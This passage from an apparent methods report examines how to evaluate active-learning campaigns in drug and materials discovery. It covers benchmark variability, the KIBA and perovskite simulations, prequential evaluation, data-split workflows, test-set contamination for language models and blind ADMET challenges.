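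The ranking was much more stable when averaged over seven datasets. Margin sampling came first and BADGE second in both draws, although BALD fell from third to fifth. When a comparison covers many datasets with few runs on each, its average ranking is therefore more trustworthy than its ranking on any one dataset.

Even with 50 runs, no strategy was best everywhere. BALD had the best rank of any practical strategy on Splice and the worst on CIFAR-10. Margin sampling did best on text and tabular data but lost to a simpler uncertainty strategy on images. Werner and colleagues built two artificial datasets to test for specific weaknesses. Honeypot contains a cluster of noisy items that uncertainty-based strategies will select, and Diverging Sine misleads strategies based on clustering. Each kind of strategy failed where they expected it to. A benchmark's ranking therefore depends partly on which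 datasets its designers include.

Werner and colleagues deliberately chose their tables from datasets where most strategies clearly beat random choice, so the benchmark can't show how often guided selection would help on a new dataset. They also tuned the models' settings for the best performance on the full datasets, and they acknowledge that real projects can't obtain such large validation and test sets.

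Evaluations still commonly use three runs. *KolTa* (2026), which presents a strategy for finding chemical formulations, reports averages over three runs on each of four tasks. The new strategy won 75 of 78 paired comparisons with seven of its rivals, which is convincing even with so few runs. Against the closest rival it won five of nine comparisons, and three runs are too few to settle a result that close.

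The random baseline also needs repeated runs. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* notes that the baseline's reported performance varies by as much as 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings. A new strategy can therefore look good just because it was compared with a weak baseline result.

Surveys have also disagreed about which strategy is best. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, cite three that each favoured a different uncertainty-based strategy and two that favoured other kinds of strategy. They blame the disagreement on the many choices in each experiment, including the dataset, starting labels, batch size and model, and they ran a grid of more than 4.6 million combinations to study the effects. Lu et al. (2025), in *An Expanded Benchmark That Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling*, identify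 the pairing of models as one such choice. Uncertainty sampling works less well when one model selects the examples to label and a different model learns from them. With compatible models, it kept its advantage over other strategies on tabular data.

The drug team should therefore look for studies that resemble its project in data type, model, batch size and number of labels, though it will probably find few.

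### The KIBA experiment

Tan and colleagues' case against the fixed split, from 2021, rests mainly on a retrospective simulation in the drug team's own field. The dataset was KIBA, with its 118,254 known binding scores between drugs and proteins. Tan and colleagues started each campaign with 64 random pairs and added 64 more in every round. They compared four ways of doing this:

- *Random* picks any 64 unlabelled pairs.
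- *Greedy* picks the 64 pairs with the highest predicted binding.
- *Hybrid* picks 32 pairs greedily and 32 by uncertainty. The program trains five models from different random starting points and measures how far their predictions differ.
- *Hybrid with deletion* does the same, but after each round it also removes the eight lowest-ranked pairs from the training set. The purpose is to get rid of unhelpful labels from the early rounds, when the model was poor.

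They scored each campaign by coverage, the share of the 1,000 truly strongest pairs that also appear among the model's 1,000 highest predictions. Their printed formula has a mistake. It divides the *union* of the two lists by 1,000, which would give at least 1 for any model. If the lists had 300 pairs in common, the union would hold 1,700 and the formula would give 1.7. The text describes the overlap, and that gives 0.3:

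$$C=\frac{|\text{predicted top 1,000}\cap\text{true top 1,000}|}{1{,}000}.$$

Each run stopped when coverage reached 0.3 or after 300 rounds. The hybrid strategy reached 0.3 with 10,816 labels, and the version with deletion needed 9,408. Random and greedy selection had not reached it at 19,136 labels (299 batches of 64), so they stopped at the round limit. The table shows average coverage over ten runs.

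| Labels | Random | Greedy | Hybrid | Hybrid with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.049 ± 0.019 | 0.032 ± 0.022 | 0.059 ± 0.030 | 0.054 ± 0.019 |
| 6,000 | 0.065 ± 0.012 | 0.071 ± 0.077 | 0.111 ± 0.067 | 0.120 ± 0.085 |
| 9,000 | 0.070 ± 0.007 | 0.092 ± 0.106 | 0.277 ± 0.070 | 0.284 ± 0.047 |
| 12,000 | 0.107 ± 0.066 | 0.151 ± 0.129 | above 0.300 | above 0.300 |

By 9,000 labels, hybrid selection is clearly better than random choice. If the ± values are standard deviations over the ten runs, as they are in Tan and colleagues' graph, the difference of 0.207 is about nine times its standard error. Greedy selection was erratic. In one run it tried most of the available drugs on a single protein before moving on, which illustrates why a strategy needs some exploration.

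The evidence for deletion is much weaker. At 9,000 labels, deletion improved coverage by 0.007, with a standard error of about 0.027 on that difference. The error bars overlap almost completely at every size where both averages are available, and at 3,000 labels the version without deletion had slightly higher coverage.

Tan and colleagues don't say whether the 9,408 labels are all those acquired or only those kept. Each round adds 64 labels and discards eight, so the training set grows by 56. The total could be labels acquired, since it equals 147 × 64, or labels kept, since it also equals 168 × 56, provided that the initial batch lost eight as well. If it is labels kept, the campaign acquired up to 168 × 64 = 10,752 labels, only 64 fewer than the 10,816 that the hybrid strategy used without deletion, and the saving would shrink from 13% to 0.6%.

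The same doubt applies to the table. A training set with 9,000 labels left after deletion would have taken up to about 10,290 labels to build, and the plain hybrid strategy had nearly reached its target by then. A laboratory has to pay for every assay, even if the program later discards the result. However, discarded pairs return to the pool and can be selected again. A laboratory would reuse the old result instead of paying twice, so it might buy slightly fewer labels than this count suggests.

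The model was weak. It received each drug and protein only as an identity code, with no information about its structure, so it could not make an informed prediction about a drug until the campaign had labelled a pair containing it. Tan and colleagues also left the settings untuned, which is one of the five pitfalls. The effect shows in the random runs. At 9,000 labels, a random campaign has measured 7.6% of all pairs and so, on average, 7.6% of the top 1,000. The model's coverage was 7.0%, so its list of predictions contained no more of the strongest pairs than the measurements did. A better model might have narrowed or widened the gap between random and guided selection.

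Some labels may also be missing from the totals. The program stopped training each model when its performance on validation data stopped improving, but Tan and colleagues don't report how many labels the validation data needed. Computing the coverage in order to stop at 0.3 also required all 118,254 scores, so a real project could not use that stopping rule.

The experiment supports hybrid selection over purely random or purely greedy selection in a campaign with many thousands of labels. But it offers the drug team little guidance, because at 3,000 labels, more than seven times the team's budget, ten runs were not enough to distinguish hybrid selection from random selection.

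### A better predictor that finds less

Boley and colleagues checked a simulation against real campaigns, which few researchers have the resources to do. They searched a family of crystals called double perovskite oxides for materials with a high bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression. Because each label was a quantum-mechanical calculation, they could run full campaigns without a laboratory, but they still needed more than a thousand new calculations.

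They compared random forests with Gaussian processes. A random forest's uncertainty is the spread of its trees' predictions. A Gaussian process gives each prediction a bell curve that widens as the material becomes less similar to those already labelled. They combined each model with two selection strategies. *Pure exploitation* picks the material with the highest prediction. *Expected improvement* picks the one that should beat the best value so far by the most on average, so a material with a middling prediction can be chosen if the prediction is uncertain enough.

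In cross-validation on the initial data, the random forest had lower squared error and better log loss, a score that accounts for the model's predicted uncertainty. But in the real campaigns, the Gaussian process found stiffer materials. With expected improvement, it reached an average bulk modulus of 1.75 eV/Å³ within 35 rounds, the highest of the four combinations.

The forest had lower squared error than the Gaussian process even on the materials later examined in the campaigns, so its predictions were not the problem. But its log loss on those materials got worse as its training set grew, so its uncertainty estimates were misleading. A strategy that uses uncertainty to choose what to examine can choose poorly with such a model, and a test of average error would not reveal this.

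The researchers could have tried to predict which selection method would work best by simulating campaigns on the initial data alone. If the project has $N$ labels and the full population has $M$ materials, the simple approach is to treat the $N$ labelled materials as the whole population, reveal $n$ of them as starting labels, and use the rest as the pool. The fraction $n/N$ should be close to $N/M$, the labelled fraction in the real project. With the drug team's 400 labels and 20,000 compounds, the simulation would have eight starting labels and a pool of 392.

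When Boley and colleagues tried this for the perovskites, the results were misleading. According to Nair and Foppa, the Gaussian process with expected improvement appeared to perform about as well as the random forests and no better than random choice.

The initial data almost certainly contain too few of the exceptional materials on which the campaign's success depends. The numbers of labels and candidates are also far too small. A model trained on eight labels behaves differently from one trained on 400, and finding something good among 392 candidates is much easier than finding it among 20,000, most of which are irrelevant.

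Nair and Foppa still consider such trials useful for choosing a combination of model and strategy, but they warn that the results may not carry over to a different pool. They give the perovskite search as an example where the results did not carry over.

### Adjusting the simulation for rare finds

Boley and colleagues propose a more realistic simulation that needs only the initial labels. It is meant to recreate a search with the right numbers of exceptional and ordinary items. For the drug team with 400 random labels, it would work as follows.

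1. **Estimate how many better compounds exist.** Let $\alpha$ be the share of the population at least as good as the best item labelled so far. For a random sample of $N$, that share is $1/(N+1)$ on average, or 1 in 401. In a catalogue of 20,000 this comes to about 50 compounds.

2. **Hide the best labels.** The team ranks its 400 compounds by strength and removes the top 50. These stand in for the exceptional compounds that a real search has yet to find.

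3. **Make a starting set.** From the 350 that remain, the team draws 400 times with replacement, so some compounds appear more than once and others not at all. The simulated campaign then starts with as many labels as the real one, and none of them belongs to a hidden compound.

4. **Build a full-size pool.** The pool contains the 50 hidden compounds and 19,950 slightly altered copies of the ordinary compounds that step 3 left out.

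5. **Run the campaigns.** The team tries each combination of model and strategy on this pool, records the best compound found after each round, and averages over many repeats. Boley and colleagues used 20.

On the perovskite data, this procedure correctly picked the Gaussian process with expected improvement as the best of the four combinations, both for the highest value found and for total reward over the campaign. It used none of the thousand extra calculations.

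That is a single demonstration on one property of one family of materials. Guessing at random would have picked the right combination one time in four. Boley and colleagues also knew the real results when they presented the method, so it has not yet predicted a winner in advance. The real results are also somewhat uncertain, since the winning combination had only five real runs and the others had nine or ten.

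Boley and colleagues don't explain how they estimated $\alpha$ or how they altered the copies. The formula in step 1 works only if the starting sample is random, not if a model or a chemist selected the labels. The copies are especially worrying when there are few labels. Drawing 400 times from 350 compounds leaves out only about 111, and each of those would have to supply around 180 copies. The simulated catalogue would then consist of 111 tight clusters, which might favour strategies that a real catalogue would not.

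The hidden compounds are also less exceptional than the ones they represent. They are the top 1/8 of the compounds the team has labelled, while the real targets are the top 1/400 of the catalogue. The simulation may still rank the strategies correctly if the strongest compounds in the catalogue resemble the merely good ones, but not if they belong to a chemical family the team has never sampled, because the old labels contain no information about that family.

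### Mixing strategies in one campaign

A team that doesn't know beforehand which strategy is best could try several and adjust as results come in. Existing methods for doing this usually apply one strategy per round and score it by the outcome. That works badly when a project has only ten rounds, because the team may use several of them on poor strategies.

Gupta and Lopez (2026), in *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning*, divide every batch among the strategies instead. With four strategies, each would choose ten of the drug team's next 40 compounds. Once the results are in, their method, FractAL, estimates how each group of ten affected the model's error on a validation set. It does this with influence functions, a mathematical approximation of how the model would change if those labels had slightly more weight, so it doesn't need to retrain the model for every strategy.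 It then changes the shares:

$$q_k=\frac{p_k\,e^{\eta r_k}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\eta r_j}},$$

where $p_k$ is strategy $k$'s current share, $r_k$ is its estimated benefit, averaged over recent rounds, and $\eta$ controls the size of the change. A small minimum share keeps every strategy in use.

The changes can be abrupt. Gupta and Lopez set $\eta$ so that the largest benefit, positive or negative, gives an exponent of 3 or −3. If the four benefits were in the proportions 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the best strategy would go from ten places to about 29 in the next batch, and the worst would drop to one. In the drug project, that change would be based on ten assays per strategy. The method is meant for experiments that measure thousands of items at once, which give steadier estimates.

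They tested FractAL on seven set-ups, including two with data from genetic experiments on immune cells. Each of the five other adaptive methods did worse than random choice on at least one set-up, whereas FractAL matched or beat every method it was compared with, including random choice. Its advantage was sometimes small. In one CIFAR-10 set-up, random choice reached 69.4% accuracy, FractAL 70.2% and the other adaptive methods 67.5% to 68.3%. The best single strategy reached 71.2% and the worst 58.7%, so using the worst would have lowered accuracy by 10.7 percentage points compared with random choice, while using the best would have raised it by only 1.8.

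FractAL also needs labelled validation data, which the drug team would have to buy. A simpler option is to give each strategy a fixed, equal share of every batch. On the three ordinary regression datasets that Gupta and Lopez tested, this beat random choice each time and came close to FractAL. On one of them, the squared error was 0.062 with equal shares, 0.058 with FractAL and 0.079 with random choice. On CIFAR-10, equal shares did worse than random choice by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. For a team with 400 assays and no validation set, an equal split between random choice and two or three reasonable strategies may be the safest option, because it needs no extra labels and limits the damage if one of the strategies is bad.

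## Evaluation that follows the order of the data

Whichever selection strategies the drug team uses, it can also test its current model on every batch it buys. The team only has to record the model's predictions before the laboratory returns the results.

### Predicting each batch before measuring it

The statistician Philip Dawid set out this approach in 1984 and called it *prequential*, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". In a project that buys labels in batches, each round has four steps:

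1. The team trains a model on all the labels it has.
2. It chooses the next batch and records a prediction for every item in it.
3. The laboratory measures the batch, and the team computes the average loss of the recorded predictions.
4. The batch joins the training data.

If $B_t$ is batch $t$, with $b$ items, and $f_{t-1}$ is the model trained on all the earlier batches, the error in round $t$ and the average over $T$ rounds are

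$$e_t=\frac1b\sum_{i\in B_t}\ell\big(f_{t-1}(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad \bar e=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}e_t .$$

The average starts with the second batch because there is no model before the first.

Prequential evaluation needs no extra labels. In the 400-assay project, the team can check 360 predictions from batches two to ten and still use all 400 labels for training. The procedure amounts to a time split with a new cut before every batch. Guess-and-Learn scores its models in the same order.

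However, the score from a single batch is imprecise. With 40 compounds and an accuracy of 0.80, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.12. Averaging over nine batches narrows the margin, but the average describes nine models that the team has since replaced, and the model trained on all 400 labels is still untested.

### Five generations of explosives

In *Active Learning for Generalizable Detonation Performance Prediction of Energetic Materials*, Ullberg, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a model this way while searching for new explosives. The model predicts detonation velocity, the speed at which the shock front travels through the material. To get each label, they ran a DFT calculation and converted the result to a velocity using either the Kamlet–Jacobs equations, which are short formulas, or CHEETAH, a more detailed thermochemical program.

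They began with about 17,000 molecules, called generation 0, from a database of crystal structures. In each of five further generations, they ranked about 1.5 billion candidates by expected improvement, labelled roughly the top 5,000 and retrained a neural network. They tested each network on the generation that came after its training data. The table shows the average absolute errors in metres per second.

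| Training data | Test molecules | Error against Kamlet–Jacobs | Error against CHEETAH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 | Held-out part of generation 0 | 112 | 173 |
| Generation 0 | Generation 1 | 399 | 683 |
| Generations 0–2 | Generation 3 | 177 | 206 |
| Generations 0–3 | Generation 4 | 730 | 2,105 |
| Generations 0–4 | Generation 5 | 267 | 275 |

Accuracy fell sharply twice. The error on generation 1 was three to four times the error on the held-out part of generation 0. The error against CHEETAH on generation 4 was ten times the error on generation 3, which is very large given that most of the original molecules had velocities below 6,000 metres per second.

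Ullberg and colleagues looked for structural explanations. Generation 4 contained many 1,3-dioxolane rings, which the model had not seen before, and they think this probably contributed to the failure. In generation 1, 15% of molecules had more than one hydroxyl group, compared with 7% in generation 0, but this increase can't explain the first failure by itself. Even if all of the model's original error had come from these molecules, the increase would have raised the average error only from 112 to 240. The model must also have made larger errors on individual molecules, so the hydroxyl groups are probably a sign of a broader change in chemistry.

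Generation 5 mostly filled gaps between the earlier generations, which may be why the error fell again. The final model was trained on all the generations, so there is no later generation to test it on. Ullberg and colleagues used it to screen the 1.5 billion candidates and found about 10,000 with velocities predicted by both methods to be above 7,500 metres per second. They had stopped adding generations because the largest expected improvement had dropped to 2 metres per second. But expected improvement depends on the model's own predictions and uncertainties, so a low value doesn't rule out another surprise like generation 4.

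### What a selected batch measures

The errors in the table are for molecules the strategy ranked near the top of the library, so they don't estimate the model's average error over all 1.5 billion candidates.

Selection can make a model look biased even when it is right on average. Suppose 100 compounds all have a true strength of 6.0, and the model predicts 6.5 for half of them and 5.5 for the other half. Its errors average zero. But if the team buys the 40 compounds with the highest predictions, every prediction in that batch will be 0.5 too high. This would not show that the model overestimates the whole catalogue, but the team should expect the next batch of top-ranked compounds to be weaker than predicted too. For planning that batch, the prequential error is more useful than the catalogue-wide average error.

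A change in error from one batch to the next is also hard to interpret, because the model and the batch both change. In the search for explosives, the error against the Kamlet–Jacobs equations fell from 730 on generation 4 to 267 on generation 5. The model had gained 5,000 labels, but the new molecules were probably easier as well. A team can separate the two effects by keeping its old models and testing two of them on the same batch. Here, the team would also predict generation 5 with the network trained only up to generation 3, which takes a little computing time and no new labels.

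### Where new labels go

Prequential evaluation tests the model once on each new batch, then trains it on that batch. A team that also needs validation labels, for instance to choose a model's settings, has to decide how to divide each new batch. Raykar and Saha (2015) propose three workflows for this in *Data Split Strategies for Evolving Predictive Models*: parallel dump, serial waterfall and hybrid.

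In a *parallel dump*, the team divides every new batch among the existing training, validation and test sets. A batch of 96 labels might be split into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 16 for testing. The test set then represents everything measured so far. But each batch goes into both training and testing, so this is a random split done batch by batch, and it hides drift in the same way. If a selection strategy picked the batches, the test set also overrepresents the kinds of examples that strategy tends to select.

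In a *serial waterfall*, the whole new batch becomes the test set, the previous test set becomes the validation set, and the previous validation set joins the training data. As in a time split, the model is always tested on newer items than those it was trained on. The drawback is that each label can't be used for training until two rounds after it arrives. In the 400-assay project, training could not begin until the third batch arrived, unless the team put the first batch straight into the training data.

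After six batches of 96, both workflows have 384 labels for training, 96 for validation and 96 for testing. The parallel dump's training set includes part of every batch, while the waterfall's includes all of the first four and none of the last two. After twelve batches, the parallel dump has 768 training labels and 192 in each of the other sets, while the waterfall has 960 for training and 96 in each of the others. The waterfall therefore uses fewer labels for evaluation in a long project, but it keeps the two most recent batches out of training, which matters most when the chemistry is changing quickly.

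A *hybrid* combines the two. One version would put 16 random picks from each batch into a permanent test set and use the other 80 for one round of validation before training on them. After six batches, this would give 400 labels for training, 80 for validation and 96 for testing.

### Using one test set every round

Raykar and Saha emphasize the bias that comes from reusing the same validation or test set. This bias arises even if nobody trains on the test labels. Suppose the team tries five settings in each of six rounds, scores all 30 models on the same 96 compounds and keeps the best. If every model has a true accuracy of 0.80, each score has a standard error of about 0.04. If the scores were independent, the highest would average about 0.88, or about two standard errors above the true accuracy. Real models share many mistakes, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

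The same bias can arise across a field when many groups compete on a public test set. *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance* (2023) warns that the best published score is then too optimistic, but that researchers still judge new methods against it.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes the ideal as a continuous stream of new data for training, validation and testing. A team that buys labels in batches has such a stream. It can choose settings on older labels, commit to one model and use the next batch for a single test. If it tries ten models on that batch and reports the best score, that score will again tend to overstate how well the model performs on new data.

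### Sixteen random picks in every batch

The team needs some randomly chosen test compounds to measure how the model performs across the pool, because a selected batch can't show that. The team doesn't have to buy them all at the start.

Suppose a project has six batches of 96 compounds, one for each well in a standard laboratory plate. Before each batch, the team draws 16 compounds at random from the pool, then uses its selection strategy to choose the other 80. The team never trains on the random picks while using them for testing. By the end, it has 480 training labels and 96 test labels, which are a sixth of the 576-label budget.

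On the invented learning curve for model B, training on 480 labels instead of 576 raises the error only from 0.43 to 0.44. The loss of useful finds can be larger. If 30 of 20,000 compounds are active, the 96 random picks will contain an average of 0.14 active compounds. At the rate in the earlier example, where a guided campaign found 12 in 400 assays, 96 guided picks would contain about three.

The team can use these labels in two ways, which measure different things. The first is to test each model only on the next 16 compounds the team draws. The first group can't be used this way because no model exists yet, and each later group gives an imprecise score, with a margin of about ±0.20 at an accuracy of 0.80. Pooling the results doesn't fix this, because it mixes the latest model's results with those of earlier models. If the five tested models have true accuracies of 0.60, 0.68, 0.74, 0.78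 and 0.80, the 80 results will average about 0.72, which is a fair summary of the project so far but well below the accuracy of the latest model.

All the random picks collected so far make a better test set for the current model, and they can be used this way because no model has trained on them. After six rounds, the margin is about ±0.08. The early rounds remain a problem because there are only 32 test labels after the second batch.

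The result also depends on how the pool changes. The six batches remove less than 3% of a fixed catalogue of 20,000 compounds, so the 96 picks are nearly a random sample of the whole catalogue. The team could make the sample exactly random by drawing all 96 at the start, keeping them away from the selection strategy and measuring 16 in each round. *Model predictivity assessment* (2022) describes methods that also choose test items without using their labels, but systematically instead of at random. A team can therefore select the items before running any experiments, so the results can't influence the choice.

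If the pool grows, early picks no longer represent it. Suppose the pool starts with 10,000 compounds, and chemists add 10,000 from a new series before the fourth batch. The first three draws add 48 old compounds to the test set, and the last three add about 24 old and 24 new ones. Old compounds then make up about 75% of the test set but only half of the pool.

If the final model has an accuracy of 0.85 on old compounds and 0.65 on new ones, its plain test score will be about

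$$0.75\times0.85+0.25\times0.65=0.80,$$

while its accuracy over the current pool is

$$0.50\times0.85+0.50\times0.65=0.75.$$

The team can correct this by scoring the two groups separately and weighting them by their shares of the pool. This widens the margin of error to about ±0.10, because 24 compounds now account for half of the weight. A series that enters just before the last batch would have only a few random picks, and no weighting could make its score precise.

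LURE could use the other 80 labels in each batch to improve the estimate, as long as the strategy drew them with known probabilities and the model under test had not trained on them. Even without this correction, the 80 selected compounds in each round show how well the model predicts the kind of compound the team is buying, while the random picks show how well it predicts the rest of the pool. If a model does well on the random picks but badly on the selected ones, it may still be good for the catalogue as a whole, but the team shouldn't rely on its shortlist.

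### Tests on results that models may have read

Language models raise a different problem, because their training text may include published papers that contain the test answers. Splitting the data by date doesn't prevent this if the training text is more recent than the test set.

In *AssayBench*, De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this in a benchmark of 1,920 tasks from CRISPR screens. In such a screen, researchers change the activity of thousands of genes, typically one per cell, and record which changes affect the cell's behaviour. The model reads a description of an experiment and ranks the 100 genes most likely to have an effect. A score of 0 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

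De Brouwer and colleagues split the tasks by publication year. The training set has 1,349 tasks from screens published before 2021, the validation set has 218 from 2021, and the test set has 334 from later years. This split is a fair test of a model that learns only from the training tasks. But a language model may have been trained on most of the test papers, so the team added a second test set, LaTest, with 19 screens from five papers published between September 2025 and April 2026.

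| Method | Score on the main test set | Score on LaTest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.157 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.147 | 0.098 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.145 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with an optimised prompt | 0.141 | 0.140 |
| Gene frequency in similar training screens | 0.133 | 0.089 |
| Neural network trained on the benchmark | 0.057 | 0.066 |

The scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 fell by about 30%, while the small neural network's score rose slightly. De Brouwer and colleagues consider this consistent with the language models having read about some of the older screens. They also found that Gemini 3 Pro did better on screens from highly cited papers, and that citation counts explained most of the apparent effect of publication year. Widely discussed results are more likely to appear in training text.

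The drop on LaTest is weak evidence of memorisation, though. The gene-frequency method only counts how often each gene had an effect in earlier screens of the same broad type, so it can't have memorised the test papers, yet its score also fell by a third. In LaTest, 17 of the 19 screens measure molecular outputs, such as the activity of a signalling pathway, compared with about 12% of screens in the main test set. De Brouwer and colleagues found these screens harder to predict than screens of cell survival. The language models' scores could therefore have fallen by the same amount without memorisation.

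The citation result is better evidence, but highly cited screens may also be cleaner or involve better-understood biology. LaTest's 19 screens come from only five papers, which is too few to settle the question. The best language models still beat the other methods on LaTest, so memorisation probably doesn't explain all of their advantage.

LaTest required no new experiments, but it will go out of date. Any model whose training text includes those five papers may have been trained on the answers. De Brouwer and colleagues plan to add newly published screens every quarter, which makes the benchmark a moving test set like the serial waterfall. Scores from different quarters will then be hard to compare unless researchers also rerun the older models on the new screens.

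### Blind challenges

A *blind challenge* avoids the problem by using unpublished results. The organisers release the test compounds without their labels, collect predictions from many teams and then score the predictions. The labels already exist, so this isn't strictly a prospective test, but the participants can't look them up.

Three organisations ran such a challenge in early 2025. ASAP Discovery, a consortium that develops antiviral drugs, supplied the data. Polaris, a benchmarking platform, hosted the challenge, and OpenADMET, an open-science project, helped to organise it. The compounds were potential drugs that target the main protease, an enzyme that the viruses behind Covid-19 and MERS need to replicate. Health Tech World's *Global AI challenge tests Covid drug discovery* (2025) reports that 66 teams took part.

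The challenge had three parts. In the first, teams predicted how strongly each compound blocks the two enzymes. In the second, they predicted five ADMET (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity) properties, which affect how the body handles a drug. In the third, they predicted how compounds fit into both enzymes, using crystal structures of only the Covid-19 enzyme. The organisers scored this part by the share of predicted positions within 2 ångströms of the measured one, as Polaris (2024) had announced.

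The final ADMET leaderboard had 39 submissions, according to Polaris' *Unblinded Dataset for the ADMET challenge*. The organisers have since published the answers, so the data are now a public benchmark that later models can train on, and nobody can repeat the blind test.

A larger challenge began on 27 October 2025. Macinchem's *OpenADMET challenge* (2025) reports that Expansion Therapeutics released the ADMET data from its drug programmes. Participants had to predict the properties of late-stage compounds from earlier data in the same programmes, so the test followed the order of the company's work. The data included more than 7,000 compounds and 25,000 measurements, and more than 370 teams took part, according to Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026).

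OpenADMET counted over 4,000 submissions, about eleven per participant. Participants could see their scores on a live leaderboard during the challenge, which creates the same danger as reusing one test set every round. The organisers guarded against this by ranking the teams in January 2026 on a separate held-out part of the data, as Collaborative Drug Discovery's *ExpansionRx–OpenADMET Blind Challenge* (2025) explains.

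Alex Rich of the startup Inductive Bio came first and Daniel Crusius of deepmirror came fourth. Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying a Focused Modeling Strategy in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026) reports that the top ten included large drug companies, academic groups and biotechnology firms. Swain, who works at OpenADMET, points out in *Peak Performance or Just Noise?* that the differences between top entries are often smaller than the noise in the data, so their exact order means little. Hiding the labels prevents participants from fitting them, but it doesn't make a test set large enough to separate the best models.

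In April 2026, OpenADMET launched another challenge, this time with a large dataset it had generated itself. The compounds act on PXR, a human receptor that can cause harmful interactions between drugs. OpenADMET's *Blind Challenges* describes two tracks, one for predicting how strongly compounds activate the receptor and one for predicting how they bind to it.

Blind challenges need thousands of unpublished labels, so a small project can't run one for itself. They become affordable when a company has already paid for the measurements or a funder wants a public dataset. Every team receives the same training data and predicts the same compounds, so these challenges test only prediction and can't show which team would have chosen the best experiments. The results mainly help the drug team choose which types of model to try.

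### When a fixed test set is better

A fixed test set is still the cheaper way to compare many models. The drug team can score 20 models on the same 96 random compounds without further assays, whereas a fresh set of 96 for each model would take 1,920. Sharing a test set also makes the comparison between any two models more precise. If the team has tried many models, it should still confirm the best-scoring one on new labels.

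The same advantage applies to tracking progress on a stable population. If a company's chemists keep asking for solubility predictions on a similar mix of compounds, a fixed random sample of that mix shows whether this year's model is better than last year's. If the company tested on a new batch each year, scores could rise just because the compounds were easier. The company would need to check periodically that the mix hasn't changed, and replace the sample if it has.

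Baygin and colleagues consider a simple hold-out entirely defensible if it separates the right units, contains enough cases and stays untouched during development. The right unit is whatever will be new when people use the model, such as a patient, a hospital or a chemical series. They think more elaborate procedures may add little when a model is specified in advance and tested once on a large enough set.

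A fixed split can match results in live use if it separates the right units. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, studied models that assign product codes to purchase records. Organisations often buy the same things again, so when California's state purchases were split at random, 60.7% of the test descriptions also appeared in the training data. A simple classifier was right on 56.0% of these repeated descriptions and 31.9% of the new ones. Its overall accuracy of about 46% on the random split overstates how well it handles new descriptions. Grouping identical descriptions before splitting prevents this overlap.

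The random split also hid a difference between models on one of the two datasets. Under that split, a method that copies the code of the most similar known item could not be distinguished from a fine-tuned language model. The language model was 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points ahead under three stricter splits, which grouped identical descriptions, followed time or held out whole suppliers.

Gupta then compared the estimates for new descriptions with results from a commercial system that three organisations were using. Human reviewers accepted 32.4% of its suggestions on comparable items (95% interval 29.7% to 35.2%). Both benchmark estimates, 31.9% and 34.8%, fall inside that interval. The match may be partly luck, since the organisations used their own categories and a reviewer may accept a suggestion that would be scored as wrong on the benchmark.
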